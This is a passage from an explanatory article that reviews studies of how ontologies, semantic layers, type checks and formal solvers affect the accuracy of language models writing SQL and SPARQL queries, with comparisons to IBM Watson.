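| Three that it does not | SQL | 48.3% | 70.0% | 100% |
| | Semantic layer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | SQL | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| | Semantic layer | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |

Across all 11 questions, the layer's lead shrank from 28 points to 8, but it is still large on the questions the layer covers. A system that used the layer where possible and SQL elsewhere would score about 92% with Sonnet and 100% with Codex. This fallback would be easy to arrange, because the layer returns an error when it can't express a question. When Ganz and Perigaud asked a language model to fill the gap in coverage, it wrote three more tables, and the layer could then handle every question. On the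 improved tables, Sonnet scored 98.2% with the layer and 90.0% with SQL, and Codex scored 100% and 84.1%.

Plain text can produce gains of a similar size. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested three models on 100 questions about a retail database, giving them the table definitions with and without four kilobytes of notes on business terms and how the data worked. A note might specify, for example, that revenue excludes cancelled orders. The notes raised accuracy from 46–51% to about 68% for all three models. Both researchers work for Cube, another vendor of semantic layers, but they also cite BIRD, an academic test in which a one-sentence hint raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9% and human experts' from 72.4% to 93.0%. People gained about as much from the hint as the model did, which suggests that the questions lacked information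 that even experts could not infer.

Several studies suggest that models process an ontology largely as text. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) found that the best models wrote correct SPARQL for every question when the prompt contained the complete ontology. Removing the explanatory comments lowered the score by 19 points. Models scored 62% with a compact version, and 19% with a version that kept the graph's structure but had no meaningful property names. These percentages appear to come from a test of only about 21 questions, so each question is worth roughly five points.

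*Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) ranks how precisely the prompt conveys the database's formal concepts as the largest influence on the queries a model writes, ahead of the model's architecture, its size and other changes to the prompt. Part of the evidence is a comparison between an existing ontology and a version rewritten by hand for a language model, but that comparison used only one model. The study also found that almost any change to the prompt altered queries it was not meant to affect. Examples may help more than either kind of description. When *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) removed one part of a query-writing system at a time, removing example queries caused the largest loss. Removing the schema made little or no difference on DBpedia, which the model seemed partly to know already.

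### An independent comparison

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, ran the most thorough of these tests, at research institutions in Krakow. They gave seven models 210 questions about UniProt, a database of proteins, and let them query it with SPARQL. Each model answered with no ontology in its prompt, with the ontology that UniProt's experts publish, and with a summary that a program had derived from the data. The summary lists the types and relations that occur in the database, and how they occur together:

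| Model | No ontology | Experts' ontology | Summary of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

The experts' ontology made almost no difference to the strongest model but roughly tripled the accuracy of Gemma, one of the weakest. On average, the seven models scored 2.1 points higher with the automatic summary than with the experts' ontology, a statistically significant difference. This advantage did not recur on Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions.

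The results probably understate how much an ontology could help with a private database. UniProt is public, so the models may have learned its vocabulary in training, and they could also explore the data with trial queries. The questions came from templates and were easy for the best models. Sonnet got only 11.8% right on questions that people had written, but Orzechowski and colleagues did not test whether an ontology in the prompt would have helped with these.

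### Checking and repairing the query

An ontology can also serve as a check on a query after the model has written it. It can state a relation's *domain*, the type of thing that may be its subject, and its *range*, the type that may be its object. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, use the example of a question about which policies an agent sold. The model's query contains this pattern, in simplified form:

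```
?agent   soldByAgent   ?policy
?agent   is a          Agent
```

The ontology declares that soldByAgent has the domain Policy and the range Agent, so the query has the relation backwards. The system detects and corrects this as follows:

1. A program treats the query's pattern as if it were a few facts, with placeholders for the unknowns.
2. It finds that the subject of soldByAgent is an Agent and looks up the domain, which is Policy.
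3. The ontology does not list Agent as a subtype of Policy, so the program reports a violation. It fills in a template to produce an English sentence explaining the fault.
4. The language model receives the query and the explanation and rewrites the query, and the program checks it again. After three failed repairs, the system answers "unknown".

On the insurance questions, GPT-4 with this method was right 72.55% of the time and wrong 19.44%, and the system answered "unknown" for the remaining 8%. Allemang and Sequeda compare the 72.55% with a first-attempt score of 42.88%, but that score excludes any correct query that the check rejected. The same prompt without a check had scored 54.2% in the earlier study, so a gain of about 18 points is a fairer estimate. Allemang and Sequeda had no control in which GPT-4 tried again without an explanation. About 30% of the faults the program reported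 were unrelated to answer types. In those cases, the query returned an internal identifier when a business user would want a readable name.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested whether such checks can tell right answers from wrong ones, using the models' real answers about UniProt. In the 3,383 answers that contained a checkable query, 15.5% were wrong, so a check that flagged answers at random would be right 15.5% of the time. The last column shows what happened when a flag caused the model to try again:

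| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that were correct | Answers fixed / spoiled by a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 28 / 5 |
| Summary of the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 3 / 1 |
| Allemang and Sequeda's six rules on the query's pattern | 34.8% | 22.1% | 22.3% | not tested |
| All eight of their rules | 87.8% | 90.2% | 15.1% | not tested |
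| Another call to the same language model | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% | 40 / 83 |
| Flag only queries that return nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 2 / 0 |

The experts' ontology was barely better than random flagging, and the difference could be due to chance. Retries after its flags still produced a small net gain of 23 correct answers, or 0.7 points. The ontology's content may have contributed little to this gain, since telling a model exactly which rule its query had broken worked no better, within the margin of error, than asking it to check its answer again.

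Allemang and Sequeda's full set of rules flagged nearly everything, probably because two of the rules flag internal identifiers in the output, which this test required. The other six rules did better than random flagging. Orzechowski and colleagues did not test the repair step with these rules, so their results weaken the case for the check more than they contradict the 72.55% figure.

Orzechowski and colleagues had two people examine 32 of the false alarms from the experts' ontologies, and the two agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of these, the query used a term that the ontology did not declare, although the data did. In the other 11, the check treated missing information as an error, for example when the database gave no type for something that the relation required to have a certain type. Under the ontology's own logic, a program would infer the missing type instead of reporting an error.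 Rhea's ontology leaves out four properties that the data uses at least 15,000 times each, and the check based on it flagged 23–63% of correct answers, depending on the model.

Watson needed declarations that pairs of types are disjoint for its strongest negative evidence. UniProt's ontology declares seven such pairs, but checking answers against them flagged none that another rule had not already flagged. Allemang and Sequeda's program doesn't need these declarations, because it treats two types as incompatible unless the ontology declares one a subtype of the other.

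Language models have made ontologies cheap to produce. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one for UniProt from a summary of the data for less than a dollar, but the quality varied. Of three drafts from the same summary, two wrongly flagged 3–7% of right answers and the third wrongly flagged 24%. In a separate test with deliberately introduced faults, ontologies written by two open-weight models wrongly flagged about 60% of the correct queries.

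### Choosing what the model reads

In ordinary RAG, a program splits documents into passages and retrieves the ones most similar to the question. *GraphRAG* adds a graph of the things the documents mention and the links between them. The program starts from the names in the question, follows links to related things, and gives the model the passages attached to them. This could help when the evidence is spread over several documents, as with the missing links in *Final Jeopardy* clues. Watson looked for those links with spreading activation. A program often builds the graph by extracting names and relations from the text, so the graph may have no type hierarchy or logical rules.

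*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) notes that GraphRAG often fails to beat ordinary retrieval, and attributes this partly to test questions that are too simple to need a graph. *LinearRAG* (2025) found that graph methods retrieved somewhat more of the evidence a question needed, but that the text they retrieved was less relevant overall, scoring 37–55% compared with 63% for ordinary retrieval. For instance, a question about the effects of climate change might bring in passages on economic policy through a weak link. Watson could handle irrelevant candidates because it scored each one afterwards, but GraphRAG puts irrelevant passages straight into the model's prompt.

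Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2026 medical study in which a GraphRAG system with an ontology reached 98% accuracy on clinical questions, compared with 37% for a GPT-4 baseline. This comparison, at least as they describe it, doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ontology and how much from giving the model relevant text to read.

### Which of Watson's problems remain

Matching words to formal terms is still difficult, although language models do it far better than Watson did. Many of the errors in *SPARQL-LLM* come from choosing the wrong one of two DBpedia properties with the same name, such as the two called "origin". Allemang and Sequeda found that GPT-4 typically linked an insurance claim directly to a policy, as most people would, although the ontology connected them through the policy's coverage.

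Much of the improvement depends on familiar names. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) proposed testing this by replacing a graph's names with meaningless ones, so that a model can't rely on what it remembers from training. Orzechowski and colleagues did this with the Rhea database, and Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96% to 68% and Qwen3.8's from 92% to 30%. Without seeing the database, Sonnet could write 46% of the Rhea queries exactly, but only 1% once the names were meaningless. Some of the drop must come from losing the ordinary meaning of words like "reaction", not only from losing memorised names. Company databases are often in between, with abbreviated names that only the staff understand.

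Structured sources also still have gaps. Watson's lookups failed when DBpedia lacked a fact, and the semantic layer scored 0% on the questions it did not cover. The newer systems can report some of these gaps, whereas a model that writes SQL can always produce something, including wrong answers that are hard to tell from right ones.

Welty and colleagues thought filtering answers by type was reasonable for a weak system but found that it hurt a strong one, and ontology checks show the same pattern. About 84 of every 100 answers to the template questions about UniProt were right. If a system withheld every answer that the experts' ontology flagged, it would lose 14 of the right answers and remove only 3 of the 16 wrong ones. On the harder, human-written questions, Sonnet was usually wrong, and the same rule would remove roughly 30 wrong answers for every one or two right ones, though this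 estimate is rough because Sonnet gave so few right answers. Asking the model to retry flagged answers is a softer use of the check, since the model can keep its first answer.

Neither approach detects a query that has the right types but the wrong meaning, and Watson's type checks had the same limit. Orzechowski and colleagues give an invented example in which the question is who founded Dublin and the query returns everyone born there, yet every type fits. When they altered correct queries to change the meaning, for instance by replacing a minimum with a maximum, the experts' ontology caught none of the 245 faults. Another call to a language model, which could read the question, caught all 41 of the faults it judged.

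### Language models and formal reasoners

*Multi-step Inference over Unstructured Data* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar et al., 2024) describes a platform from Elemental Cognition, a company that Ferrucci founded after Watson. Language models extract knowledge from text, and a formal system reasons with it. Kalyanpur, who had worked on Watson's YAGO component, and coauthors including Ferrucci argue that a language model alone, or with RAG, often lacks the precision and consistency that medicine, law and finance require.

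*LLM-ARC* (2024) shows how such a pairing can work. A language model translates a problem from English into a logic program, and Clingo, a freely available solver, runs it. If the program has an error, Clingo reports the line, and the model corrects it and tries again. To test a conclusion such as "if the star is a supernova or people have observed its brightness, then it is not a planet", the system breaks it into simple statements and joins them with "or" and "if–then", so the solver can evaluate each part. Clingo's language cannot cleanly express "there is" statements, and the triples that Lenat and Marcus criticised could not express them either.

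The company Elemental Cognition argues in *Need AI to solve complex problems?* that scheduling or planning under many constraints needs exact algorithms that would be absurd to learn from text, and that language models are useful mainly as the interface to them. It also says that language models alone "do not, and will not" solve such problems reliably. "Will not" is a prediction, and the progress that models made in writing SQL between 2023 and 2026 is a reason to be wary of it. Elemental Cognition claimed 100% accuracy on complex reasoning tasks in a press release, but it was describing its own product.

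A better argument for the hybrid is that a solver applies the same rules every time, and a person can inspect them. But the solver's conclusions depend on the language model's translation. Clingo will reject a program with a syntax error, but if the model turns "at least two" into "exactly two", the program runs and returns a valid deduction from the wrong rule. In DeepQA, evidence from text could outweigh a formal mistake. If the solver alone determines the answer, someone has to catch the mistranslation before the solver runs.
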